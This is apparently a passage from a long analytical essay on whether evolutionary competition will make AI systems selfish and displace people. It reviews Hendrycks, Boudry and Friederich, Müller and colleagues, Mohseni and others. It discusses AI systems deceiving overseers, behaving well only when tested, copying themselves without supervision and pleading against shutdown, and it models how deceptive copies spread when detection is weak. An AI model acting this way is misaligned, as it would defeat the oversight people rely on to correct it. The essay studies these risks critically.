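Each reading probably holds for a different part of the market. Hintze asked 34 models to write a program that could train copies of itself. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two of seven mid-sized open models, but none of the eighteen small models that he ran on his own computer did. For that task, several flagship models could replace one another, but the small models could not replace them. For a simple task, such as sorting emails by topic, a small model may do just as well as a flagship model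 and cost far less.

According to the OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), generative AI seems to offer opportunities to smaller firms as well as advantages to firms that already have strong capabilities. Sales also tend to be more concentrated where a few firms dominate AI innovation. This is a correlation, and it may exist because large firms can better afford research.

Competition between models depends as much on how readily users switch as on how similar the models are. A programmer whose software sends requests to a model can sometimes change supplier by editing a line or two. Someone whose chatbot remembers two years of conversations would lose more by switching, and a bank may have to repeat months of security checks. Epoch's count of 17 changes at the top of a ranking does not measure how many customers moved to the new leader, and it could be the same if none did. Difficulty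 in switching slows displacement but does not necessarily prevent it, so an inferior model with loyal users could decline for years before anyone could tell that it was losing.

### Does a general system occupy every niche?

A more general model has a wider potential niche, the range of work it could do if it had no competitors. A model that writes contracts, translates and reads X-rays overlaps with a specialist in each of those fields. But a specialist can still keep its customers if it does its job better or more cheaply. If a large general model sorts a thousand emails for a dollar and a small one sorts them equally well for ten cents, most buyers who only need emails sorted will choose the small one. The general model's realized niche is then narrower than its potential niche.

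Animals that eat many foods are often less efficient at eating each one, because a beak that can handle every seed may not be ideal for any of them. This protects specialists from generalists, but the protection may be weaker among AI systems, since a model can learn law without becoming worse at chemistry. Specialist programs still have an advantage on small jobs such as sorting emails, because a large model would use chip time that could go to drug research. A capable general model might also write the small email sorter itself, in which case the specialist program would survive but the company that used to make it might not.

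### Shared resources and people

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that, by the same logic, AI systems threaten people. The Hungarian news site 24.hu reports their claim that conflict requires no special circumstances. AI systems and people use the same resources, so an AI system that reproduces itself effectively will sooner or later take resources that people need to live.

How soon AI systems would compete with people for energy and land depends on what limits their growth first. A population stops growing when it runs out of whatever is scarcest for it, which may be something its neighbours hardly use. Gause's yeasts stopped growing with plenty of sugar left, because alcohol had built up. Similarly, AI systems that copied themselves onto every available chip would run out of chips long before they ran out of farmland. People would lose the use of many computers, which could be disastrous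 for hospitals and banks, but the copying would not by itself consume their food. The case that AI systems would compete with people for energy and land is much stronger if they can also arrange for the manufacture of more chips and power stations, because their growth would then be limited more by those resources.

Sustained growth can use up even a very large surplus. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) argues that AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3% to 15% a year. Consumption would then reach 10,000 times its present level in 66 years instead of about 312. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes a constant growth rate, and growth usually slows when a resource becomes expensive. The paper also concludes that further growth would require collecting sunlight in space, which suits the space company Blue Origin, where one of its authors works.

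In *The Limits to AIs*, a blog post written with the AI model Claude, Ugo Bardi applies Gause's result to AI systems and people. He argues that they would compete mainly for land, because solar panels and crops both need sunlight. In the extreme case, panels would cover the Earth and nothing living would remain. But he expects AI systems and people to occupy different areas, separated by something like a treeline. Trees shade out grass in the valleys, but grass survives higher up, where it is too cold for trees. Similarly, solar panels work best in deserts, where few people live, and he estimates that 30 to 40% of the Earth's ice-free land is poor for solar power but decent for people. He also expects AI systems to move mostly into space, where a panel continuously receives 1,360 watts per square metre, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on Earth.

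Competitors can coexist if they occupy different places, but a boundary like the treeline would be a weak barrier to AI systems. Trees die above the treeline, whereas a solar panel in a cloudy country still produces power. Bardi accepts that AI systems could cover those regions too, but relies on space being more attractive. Better sites elsewhere would keep AI systems out of the poorer ones only if the poorer ones weren't worth using. Similarly, a growing company may open offices in a new city and keep its old ones.

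Gause's *Paramecium* species ate the same bacteria, so their niches clearly overlapped. People eat crops, while AI systems run on electricity, and nobody has measured competition coefficients between them. Hintze also raises the principle of competitive exclusion, but concludes that no one can say whether AI shares a niche with people. Researchers can still use ecological models without assuming an answer. In *The ecology of AI risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) derive three indicators of risk from models of populations and ecosystems.

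### Trade between unequal partners

Economists argue that a better competitor need not drive out a worse one, because of comparative advantage: two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 10 programs or answer 20 letters, while a person can write 1 program or answer 10 letters. The system gives up half a program for each letter it answers, but the person gives up only a tenth of one. If two people answer 20 letters, the system has an hour free to write 10 programs. Its owner gains by paying each person anything less than the value of 5 programs, and each person gains from anything more than the value of the 1 program they could have written in that hour.

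*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) discusses a version of this argument by the economics writer Noah Smith. Smith thinks most people may keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at every task, because the total amount of AI is limited. Whether the jobs pay well depends on how limited it is. If another AI system costs $1,000 an hour and answers 20 letters in that time, a person who answers 10 could earn up to $500. If the system costs $3 an hour, which is within the range Hintze gives for renting a chip, the same person could earn at most $1.50. The person has the same comparative advantage in both cases, but the second wage is too low to pay for food.

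Economists who study full automation reach a similar result, according to Mohseni. They find that once AI can do every task, wages fall to the cost of the computing that would replace human work. Smith also allows an exception to his own argument. If people can turn energy into computing, it could be profitable to starve humans to make more AI. Growing a worker's food takes land and energy that could run machines, and if the machines earn more from those resources, their owner can outbid the worker. People who own land or shares might not need wages. The economist Robin Hanson suggests that they could live on income from property, but only under laws that AI systems also accept.

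Trade might still protect people as long as AI depends on them. At present, people mine the metals, build the chip factories and repair the power lines. Mohseni models this dependence by dividing one unit of resources between people, who receive a share x, and AI, which receives 1 − x. Without human labour and institutions, AI would be only θ times as productive, where θ is 0 if it depends on people completely and 1 if it doesn't need them at all. An AI that cares nothing for people does better by sharing only if

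1 − x > θ

The left side is proportional to what the AI produces from its share of the resources with people's help, and the right side to what it would produce from all the resources without that help. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands. People then need a quarter of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If a quarter is also enough to sustain their work, people and the AI can both gain from sharing as long as θ is below 0.75. The AI's overall capability makes no difference, because it multiplies both sides equally.

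When θ reaches 1, people can count on their quarter only if they have other leverage, namely the ability to destroy more than a quarter of the AI's output if negotiations fail. As output grows, the same damage becomes a smaller fraction of it. Even when a deal would be good for both sides, people may not get it. Bargaining guarantees each party only what it would have if talks broke down, and for people that could be less than they had before AI.

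The model treats all AI as one party and all people as another. If many AI systems had to bid against each other for human workers, people might get better terms. Mohseni also assumes, without proving it, that AI will become independent of people. That would take AI that can do all human work, or robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo have argued that new tasks for people may keep appearing, in which case AI might always depend on people.

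Alternatively, AI systems might come to share people's goals, which researchers call alignment. They might then leave people enough to live on without needing anything in return. But in the model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), the degree of alignment that natural selection favours is not necessarily enough to sustain the human population. The number of people in the model also affects how aligned AI remains, so the two populations affect each other.

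Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites on the other side, argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. That is a better argument against deliberate attack than against competition, which can do harm without hostility, as when a farmer drains a marsh where frogs live.

### Coexistence in nature

Species with conflicting interests often live side by side. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, and the wolves hunt nearby rodents instead of the young monkeys, which would be easy prey. People could destroy many bee populations but have reason to protect them, because bees pollinate crops. Most species hardly affect one another. Some writers conclude that people and AI will most likely coexist too.

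But most pairs of species coexist because they need different things. A fairer comparison would include only species that depend on the same scarce resource, and would count those that died out as well as those that survived. Bardi points out that at least five human species were alive 50,000 years ago and only ours remains. He attributes the others' extinction to niche overlap, though that is hard to establish from fossils. Chimpanzees and bonobos survive in forests where people have had less reason to live.

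Mohseni notes that partnerships in nature also often break down when one partner no longer needs the other, and that the best-known lasting ones between very unequal partners are not balanced. Domesticated animals have plenty of descendants, but people control much of their breeding. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Most of their genes have since moved into the cell's nucleus, so they can survive only inside the cell.

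### One evolutionary individual

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that growing interdependence could merge people and AI in a similar way, into a single unit that selection acts on as a whole. People might supply reproduction and energy while AI handles information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). Rainey and Hochberg see early signs in AI's influence on the choice of partners and careers, and in people's reliance on it for memory and decisions. They call the idea speculative.

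An experiment with bacteria shows how selection on pairs can keep one competitor from eliminating the other. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes 60 small wells that each began with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, identical except for the fluorescent protein they made. The green ones grew slightly faster. Every 48 hours, the researchers discarded half the wells and started two new ones from each of the rest. When they chose the surviving wells at random, only green bacteria remained after 35 rounds. When they kept the wells closest to an equal mixture, both kinds persisted, because selection among wells counteracted the advantage green still had within each one.

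The slower bacteria survived because the researchers threw away the wells in which they were losing. For people and AI, something else would have to remove pairs in which one partner does badly. Rainey suggests that society could create the conditions for this by requiring people to carry AI devices and copying parents' algorithms to their children's devices. Children would then inherit their parents' AI along with their genes, and pairs that worked well together would have more descendants. He considers such transitions easy to engineer and worries about malicious uses.

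Timing is a difficulty because a human generation lasts decades, while the leading AI model changes every few weeks. If parents replace their assistant many times before their child is grown, it is unclear what the child inherits. The process would need some part of the AI, such as a family's stored memories, to stay the same across those replacements. Even a successful merger might not produce a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation a human–AI pair would need to count as one thinker.

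Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, classes current language models as systems that persist through retraining and updates without having offspring of their own. They can change which human traits selection favours, but a person and an AI don't reproduce together as a unit. Rainey contrasts this with AI that forms its own lineages and becomes a partner, and with AI that children inherit as part of their development. A lineage that arises inside another can also come to harm it. Transmissible cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils began as the animals' own cells, then evolved into separate lineages that spread from one host to the next.

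## The argument that selection will make AI systems selfish

A transmissible cancer harms its host without intending to. Hendrycks thinks that AI systems could harm people in much the same way, because the systems that spread best will tend to be those that spread at other people's expense. He states his argument in two parts: natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and it may come to dominate AI development. Spelled out, it has four premises:

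1. Many AI systems will exist and differ from one another, and people or other AI systems will copy, adapt or imitate the successful ones.
2. Competition among companies and states will decide which systems spread, and will weaken efforts to keep them safe.
3. Selection of this kind favours selfish traits.
4. The mechanisms that produce altruism in nature will not protect people from AI systems.

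He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish and that people could lose control of their future. He thinks this will happen by default, though people may still be able to prevent it.

### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that helps an agent's own information spread, often at the expense of others. For an animal this information is its genes, and for an AI system it could be weights, code or habits that other systems imitate. The behaviour doesn't have to be intentional. A male lion that kills another male's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so genes for killing cubs spread whether or not the lion intends it.

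The definition also covers favouritism towards relatives. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder looks altruistic, but it saves relatives that carry many of the same genes. Similarly, an AI system that sacrifices itself for other AI systems and ignores people counts as selfish. In his lecture slides, Hendrycks explains "selfish" as egoistic plus nepotistic.

Most of his AI examples are undramatic. A chatbot that begs its user not to turn it off is more likely to survive, whether or not it feels anything. An AI companion that imitates a dead relative is hard to delete. A system may also help build infrastructure so complicated that only AI can run it. Even a program that takes over someone's job counts as selfish, though it may have no concept of human beings.

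This definition is so broad that it also makes a power loom selfish, so the conclusion is easier to establish but less alarming. Hendrycks also writes that selfish AI systems will have no motivation to cooperate with people, but that is a claim about motives and doesn't follow from the definition. Readers who replied to the paper online pointed out that behaviour can be selfish in this sense without a selfish motive. Parents usually care about their children for the children's own sake, yet that care spreads the parents' genes. If people prefer to keep and copy AI systems that care about them, real concern for people could likewise help a system to spread.

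### Many systems, copied and changed

Hendrycks doubts that a single system will leap ahead of all the others. He expects armies, companies and individuals to want different systems, and he notes that several models together usually give more accurate answers than one. He also cites the geneticist R. A. Fisher's theorem that populations with more variation adapt faster.

The theorem explains why a varied population would do well, but it doesn't show that anyone will produce one. Planting several kinds of wheat reduces a farmer's risk from disease, but the farmer may still plant only the kind with the highest yield. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report on the dangers of many AI agents interacting, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) think it likely that a few similar models will power many agents. The agents would then differ mainly in their instructions, tools and further training.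 Those differences are enough for the first premise, though they leave less variation for selection to act on.

Web browsers are Hendrycks's main example of evolution outside biology. Microsoft backed Internet Explorer, and some websites required it, but it became slow and insecure and users left. Microsoft retired it in 2022 and now builds its Edge browser on the same technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread even to a rival's browser. The example supports the first premise but fits the third less well, because Chrome spread by serving its users better.

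### What competition rewards

The second premise rests on a story about delegation. A company starts by giving an AI system detailed instructions for its advertisements. After a year without problems, the company asks only for a new campaign, and later it lets the system spend money and hire staff. Companies that insist on checking everything lose business to those that don't. The pressure to delegate could be even stronger in war. Hendrycks imagines commanders who might well accept a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons if the alternative were certain defeat.

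As evidence, he points to the history of AI. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlphaZero later taught itself chess by playing against itself, and its decisions were much harder to explain. Large language models then acquired abilities their developers had not expected, and within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb.

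This history shows that the field has preferred performance to transparency, but other competitive industries have become safer. Hendrycks notes that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in twenty years. Air crashes are hard to hide, and a regulator must approve each new aircraft design. So the second premise is strongest where failures are hard to see or hurt someone other than the buyer. Boudry and Friederich reject the premise more fundamentally, arguing that people do the selecting.

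### Would selfish systems do better?

Hendrycks's main reason for the third premise is that an agent with fewer restraints has more options. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law when that is safe and profitable. Its best option is therefore at least as good as the law-abiding agent's.

This holds only if nobody reacts to the list. Suppose ten clients would each pay $100 to an agent that cannot cheat them. A second agent can cheat and makes $120 per client, but five of the ten refuse to deal with it. The first agent makes $1,000 and the second $600. Hammond and colleagues give a similar case, in which an AI system earns trust because it is credibly committed to erasing any private information it receives. A restraint can therefore help an agent spread if other people can verify it.

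A company might gladly use an agent that misleads competitors, but it would not knowingly buy one that misleads the company itself. Competition among firms could therefore produce systems that are loyal to their owners and ruthless towards everyone else. Such systems could do great harm, but they would not be taking control from their owners. Hendrycks's conclusion that systems would also take control depends on owners being unable to tell what their systems are doing.

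Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticizes the argument for lacking a formal model, although evolutionary biology and economics have many. It proposes that a model account for how people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, and how they can use contracts to reward systems for good results, as employers do with staff. If the systems shirk altogether, people may stop investing in them.

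However, an AI system can please people without serving their interests. Hendrycks points out that trainers reward answers they believe to be true, so a model capable of more accurate answers than theirs may learn to repeat their mistakes. A contract that rewards apparent success has the same weakness.

A very simple model shows how much depends on detection. Suppose a deceptive version of an assistant gains 20% more copies in each round than an honest version, but people find and delete a fraction p of its copies. The ratio of deceptive to honest copies then changes in each round by a factor of

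(1 − p) × 1.2

The deceptive version's share of the population grows if this factor is above 1, which happens when people catch fewer than one in six copies. If they catch 10%, the factor is 1.08, and the deceptive version grows from 1% of the population to half in about 60 rounds. If they catch 25%, the factor is 0.9 and the deceptive version dwindles.

Hendrycks expects selfish AI systems to become harder to detect. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argues that societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without removing them, because people with these tendencies behave well when others are watching. A capable AI system could do the same during tests, but to keep this up it would need patience, skill at deception and an understanding of its own situation. Some readers who replied online suggested that developers might weed out selfish systems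 before those systems had all three. That seems possible, but only if signs of selfishness appear before the ability to hide them.

### Altruism between relatives

Animals often help one another even when doing so harms them, so the fourth premise needs its own argument. Hendrycks considers whether each of the main explanations of altruism would apply between AI systems and people.

The first is kin selection. A gene that makes animals help their relatives can spread because the relatives may carry it too. The biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule is that such help spreads if

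r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative, and r is how closely the two are related. Full siblings have an r of 0.5. If helping costs an animal one offspring and gives its sibling three more, then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, and the habit of helping spreads.

Under Hamilton's rule, kin selection favours helping another when the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by the relatedness of the two (r), exceeds the loss to the helper. AI systems and people share no genes or weights, so r is zero and no benefit is large enough. Two copies of the same model have an r of 1, so help between them spreads whenever the benefit exceeds the loss. Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but the correct version supports his conclusion that kin selection would make AI systems favour one another. He adds that people are much more closely related to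 cows than to AI systems, and would not want AI systems to treat them as people treat cows.

### Favours and reputations

Direct reciprocity doesn't require any relationship. Suppose two agents meet repeatedly, and each helps the other until the other stops. Helping costs c and brings the other b, and after each meeting there is a probability w that they will meet again. They meet 1/(1 − w) times on average, so helping throughout is worth (b − c)/(1 − w). An agent that takes the help and gives none gets b once. Helping is the better policy if (b − c)/(1 − w) is greater than b, which simplifies to

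w × b > c

Suppose an AI system gives up 1 unit to do a person a favour, and the person's favour in return is worth 4. The system gains by helping as long as the chance of another meeting is above 25%. If the person's favour is worth only 0.5, the system loses by helping even if they are certain to meet again. Hendrycks expects that once AI systems are far more capable than people, people will have too little to offer in return. He notes that people cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens. AI systems would still have favours to exchange with each other.

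In indirect reciprocity, third parties help those with a reputation for helping. Hendrycks thinks this fails for the same reason, but that is less clear, because the third parties could be other AI systems. They might see a system that had cheated its human users as a bad partner. But a farmer who slaughters cows doesn't get a reputation for cheating his neighbours. People would benefit only if AI systems saw how a system treats people as a guide to how it would treat other AI systems.

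### Groups

A group whose members make sacrifices for one another can do better than a group of egoists, even though an egoist does better than its neighbours within either group. Darwin thought that tribes with many self-sacrificing members would defeat most others. This would protect people only if mixed groups of people and AI systems did better than groups of AI systems alone, which Hendrycks doubts they would once people have little to contribute. Competition between groups can also make their members vicious towards outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, help members of their own troop and attack other troops without mercy.

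Some online replies argued that group selection could be stronger among AI systems than among animals, because AI systems might read each other's code and shut out cheats. They would also have reason to make sure the systems they create share their goals, so fewer cheats would arise within the group. This is a good reason to expect stable cooperation among AI systems, but that cooperation doesn't help people unless the systems' altruism extends to them.

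### Moral reasoning

More intelligent systems might also work out that harming people is wrong. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that people have gradually extended their concern from family and tribe to other nations and races, and AI systems might go further in the same direction. Hendrycks replies that three things would have to be true: reason can discover moral truths, people benefit when AI systems act on those truths, and the systems choose to act on them. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all three would be only 51%.

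He has particular doubts about the second. A utilitarian system, which aims for the greatest total happiness, might replace people with digital minds that use less space and energy. A system that followed Kant would not kill people or lie to them, but it might not care whether they had good lives. John Rawls asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know their place in society. People who consider this question rarely imagine that they might be an animal, such as a cow, and AI systems might leave people out in the same way.

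Evolved concern can outlast its usefulness, however, or extend beyond those who can repay it. Some people who replied online noted that humans protect animals that offer them nothing in return, and campaign against factory farming. AI systems that learned to care about people while depending on them might keep caring after that dependence ended. If caring put these systems at a disadvantage and selection continued, rivals that didn't care would gradually become more common. If the disadvantage were small or selection weak, the care could still last a long time.

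### The remedies

Hendrycks proposes three kinds of safeguard and admits that each has serious limits. The first is better training objectives, the scores developers use to reward a system during training. These can easily go wrong. One system, rewarded for hitting targets in a boat-racing game, circled the same three targets and never finished the race. To avoid committing an AI system to one set of values, he suggests a simulated "moral parliament". If people think utilitarianism has a 40% chance of being right, it gets 40% of the delegates, who bargain with the rest. But trainers can reward only behaviour they can observe. Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the tests, and an AI system could likewise behave well only when it recognised that it was being tested.

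Internal restraints would work even when nobody was watching. An artificial conscience, for example, is a separate component that blocks immoral actions before the system takes them. Researchers might also inspect a model's internal workings, though in large models these may be too complicated for people to understand. Another option is to find ways to make a model report its beliefs honestly, but a system that had deceived itself into believing a dangerous plan was safe would pass an honesty test. People deceive themselves too, and in one survey 94% of academics put themselves in the top half of their field.

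The third kind is institutional. Hendrycks suggests an "AI Leviathan", in which AI systems and people join forces against any system that tries to seize power, as early human groups did against would-be tyrants. It would fail if one system were stronger than all the others combined, and its AI members might collude against people. He suggests designing AI systems so that they need human wellbeing to function, but expects selection to work against that too. He also wants international treaties, regulation like that of aviation, and no legal rights for AI systems for several decades.

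He compares the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. If three safeguards each miss one unsafe system in five, and their failures are unrelated, together they miss only one in 125. But a system that is good at deception might get past all three, because the same skill would help it each time. He also proposes that companies and states cooperate to end the competition between them. This avoids the weakness because it removes the selection pressure that produces unsafe systems instead of trying to catch them, but it is probably the hardest of his proposals to carry out.

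### A narrower claim

Hammond and colleagues cite Hendrycks but claim less. They think it plausible that evolution gave people traits such as vengefulness and dishonesty, and say that competitive training could select for similar traits in AI systems. They don't claim that selection will dominate AI development or that the most influential systems will be selfish. They also distinguish selection pressures from competitive pressures, which can exist even when nothing adapts. For example, two companies may compete fiercely even if neither changes its product.

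They think the strongest selection pressure on today's leading models is gradient descent, the training procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to improve its score. They expect other pressures to grow, such as users and developers discarding systems that perform badly after release.

They are more specific about the conditions that would produce harmful traits, one of which is rewarding agents for doing better than others. Suppose an agent can take an action that lowers its own score by 1 point and its rival's by 3. An agent trying to get a high score won't take it, but one trying to beat its rival will, because it gains 2 points relative to the rival. Training on relative scores could therefore produce spite. Competition for a limited resource can have a similar effect, because whatever one agent gains, another loses.

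AI systems may also learn harmful traits from human writing, even without competing with one another. For example, they might learn the common mistake of assuming that one side in a negotiation can gain only what the other loses. Agents can also develop harmful skills through competition, such as manipulating one another through a shared communication channel.

These claims are easier to test than Hendrycks's forecast. Researchers could train some agents on relative scores and others on absolute scores, then compare how often each group gets into conflict. Hammond and colleagues list this as an open question. They also suggest training agents in situations that reward cooperation, and note that some language models keep cooperating under selection much better than others.

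### If no one controls what spreads

If Hendrycks is right about the kind of selection, no one decides which systems spread. In the simple model, people would then no longer delete deceptive copies, so p would be zero and any advantage in copying would be enough for the deceptive version to take over. The third premise would be almost true by definition, since systems that promote their own spread become common. Concern for people would last only where it helped a system to spread or hindered its spread very little.

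That is a serious danger, but it doesn't mean AI systems would be hostile or try to dominate people. Hendrycks says that selfishness in his sense need not involve seeking power or even self-preservation. Elephants evolve to be smaller and weaker where there are no predators, and an agent may spread its information better by giving its resources to its offspring. He also thinks that a system obsessed with making paperclips, a standard example in AI safety, would do badly against rivals without that obsession.

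How soon selfish systems would take over depends on the strength of selection and the length of a generation. If the deceptive version has a 20% advantage and nobody deletes copies, it grows from 1% of the population to half in about 25 generations. That takes about two years if a generation lasts a month, or about a day if it lasts an hour.

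## Whether AI systems are bred or left to evolve

For now, people decide which AI systems to copy. OpenAI's staff built GPT-5 and chose to release it. GPT-4 did not produce it by competing with other models and making slightly different copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich base their case against Hendrycks on this kind of control. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs differ in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Many breeds have become meek and obedient because people kill dogs that attack them or stop those dogs from breeding.

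They accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions halfway through his argument. He shows that AI systems undergo natural selection in the broad sense, which includes breeding, and then predicts that they will have the traits animals tend to evolve when nobody breeds them. Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he ignores the difference between breeding and unguided evolution because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Lewontin's conditions can be met either way, but breeding can greatly change which traits evolve. It made spaniels very different from modern wolves, though both descend from ancient wolves.

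Under Hendrycks's broad definition, even a spaniel might count as selfish, since its floppy ears help its genes spread. Boudry and Friederich grant that one can describe the genes as manipulating breeders. But this description gives no reason to expect spaniels to bite, and it adds nothing to the simple explanation that breeders like floppy ears.

Boudry and Friederich use "domestication" to mean human control over reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. A fighting dog from a line bred for viciousness is fully domesticated, and so is an AI weapon that an army has selected for deadliness. Domesticated systems are therefore not necessarily safe. An animal goes feral when it escapes and breeds without human control, and an AI system would go feral if it copied itself without supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with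 Hendrycks that feral systems competing for computing time and money would be a grave danger.

### How Darwinian is AI development?

Godfrey-Smith holds that a process can be more or less Darwinian, and he lists dimensions along which processes differ. Four of them matter most for AI.

| Dimension | Plants and animals | AI development today |
|---|---|---|
| Copying fidelity | High, with occasional errors | Almost perfect; developers introduce the changes |
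| Borrowing across lineages | Uncommon, though bacteria do it often | Constant |
| Smoothness of the fitness landscape | Small genetic changes usually have small effects | Fairly smooth for a model's weights, rugged for program code |
| Directedness | Mutations are blind and nobody chooses the survivors | Engineers plan the changes and people choose what to keep |

Cells make about one error for every 100,000 letters of DNA they copy, then repair at least 99% of those errors. The errors that remain supply the variation that selection acts on. Computers normally copy a model's weights without error, and Hintze notes that a lineage that copies itself perfectly no longer evolves.

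An animal gets its genes from its parents, but AI developers borrow methods from one another. Suppose one laboratory finds a training method that halves its costs, and its rivals adopt the method three months later. The first laboratory's models have an advantage for only three months, which is seldom long enough to displace the others. Boudry and Friederich conclude that borrowing weakens selection. That is true of selection among models, but the method itself has spread to every laboratory, and a harmful method that cut costs could spread in the same way. Borrowing might also help a system that is evolving on its own. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, as reported by Stuff, suggest that a language model could work out which functions it needs in order to survive and replicate, then find code that provides them. Bacteria also pick up useful genes from one another, but they can't search for the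 ones they need.

A fitness landscape is an imaginary map on which each point is a possible design and the height of the ground is that design's fitness. On smooth ground, a slightly altered design is about as fit as the original, so small steps can lead uphill. On rugged ground, a small step can sharply reduce fitness. The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026) points out in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that most possible computer programs crash or run for ever. One wrong character can ruin a working program. Model weights form a smoother landscape, since a tiny change to one of several billion numbers rarely matters.

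The width of a peak can count for more than its height. In a standard biological model that Harris reviews, the long-run growth of a population around a peak is

λ = f × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

Here f is the fitness at the top, d is the number of traits that vary, and ν is the square of the typical mutation size divided by the square of the peak's width. With two varying traits, a peak of height 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation (ν = 1) gives a growth factor of 0.76. A peak of height 1 that is ten times as wide (ν = 0.01) gives 0.90. The population on the lower peak wins because mutations make fewer of its offspring much less fit. Similarly, if users constantly retrained and modified their AI systems, a mediocre system that still worked afterwards might outlast a much better one that broke easily. Harris doesn't think this model fits AI systems that design their successors,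 because the model assumes random, reversible mutations.

Engineers can jump straight to a new design without passing through worse intermediate ones. They can also choose which designs to keep, which Boudry and Friederich consider the more important kind of direction. In a genetic algorithm, for example, a program varies designs at random and keeps the best, but engineers decide what counts as best. The more people direct the process, the less we can infer about AI systems from animal evolution.

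### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues draw nearly the same line between bred and feral systems, which they call breeder and ecosystem scenarios, but they don't find the comparison with livestock reassuring. Boudry answered them in a commentary in *PNAS*, which had published their paper, and at greater length in the essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which quotes their main objection. They argue that people have bred animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people control animals largely because they have more of it than animals do.

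Boudry replies that people have selected chess computers for skill for decades, and although these computers now far outplay every grandmaster, they are no harder to control. This is good evidence that greater ability doesn't by itself make a system try to escape. But a chess program can only play chess, so it couldn't escape whatever its goals were. A general agent may be able to write software, rent a server and persuade a technician, so its goals matter much more.

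Feral systems could be dangerous without being cleverer than people. Müller and colleagues think that the level of complexity a system needs to keep evolving greater complexity may be a more important threshold than human-level intelligence. The rabies virus has only five genes, yet it makes infected dogs more likely to bite, which spreads the virus. *Robot Evolution*, an earlier paper on the ethics of evolving physical robots, argues that robots with the intelligence of animals could do serious harm, especially if they cooperated as ants and wasps do.

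The speed at which AI could evolve makes the breeder's job harder. An AI agent could write a method it has learned into a memory that all its successors use, whereas a dog that learns to open a gate can't pass the trick on through its genes. Hintze calls this kind of change Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. Steels told the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that the potential speed of AI evolution is "deeply alarming". But the breeder can also use this speed, because a company that corrects a fault can update every copy it runs within hours.

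In their reply of July 2026, Müller and colleagues add that nobody will understand the inner workings of complex AI systems, so people will have to judge them by their behaviour. Such tests, they say, can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He and Friederich had already conceded that the method sometimes goes wrong. New potato varieties, for example, have often turned out to be poisonous because breeding had reactivated a dormant gene.

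A poisonous potato variety harms a few people before the breeder discards it, but a company may release an AI system to millions of users at once. If testers run a system 10,000 times without a catastrophe, they can be 95% confident only that catastrophes occur in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 runs. At that rate, a million uses could still produce about 300 catastrophes.

### Many breeders

AI has no single breeder, because anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and pass it on. Müller and colleagues therefore think the situation is closer to ecology than to animal breeding. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for whatever holds users' attention, and criminals may select for skill at breaking into computers.

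Boudry replies that medieval crops had no central breeding programme either. Thousands of farmers saved seed from the plants they preferred, often without thinking about it. He thinks people's varied tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will evolve towards one type, just as owners with different tastes have bred many types of dog. If criminals breed AI systems for crime, the harm comes from the criminals' intentions, just as the harm from cigarettes comes from the companies that designed them to be addictive.

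Tastes may vary less than this suggests, because almost everyone enjoys praise. Darwin described how people can change a breed without meaning to, by keeping the animals they like best, and he called this unconscious selection. Users could make AI systems more flattering in the same way, by each keeping the assistant they like best. This is breeder selection, because people do the choosing, but it can produce a trait that nobody planned and that many users would reject if asked. It is much less likely to produce a system that resists being turned off, because users can stop choosing it.

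The same question of who chooses arises in laboratories. Boudry and his opponents disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that selects a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests whether the change is useful. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem because the agents also get better at writing new agents. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, which consist of fixing software bugs and solving programming puzzles. By the definition both sides use, this is still breeding. It would stop being breeding if the agents could decide which versions to run and on whose computers.

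### Does a market breed for safety?

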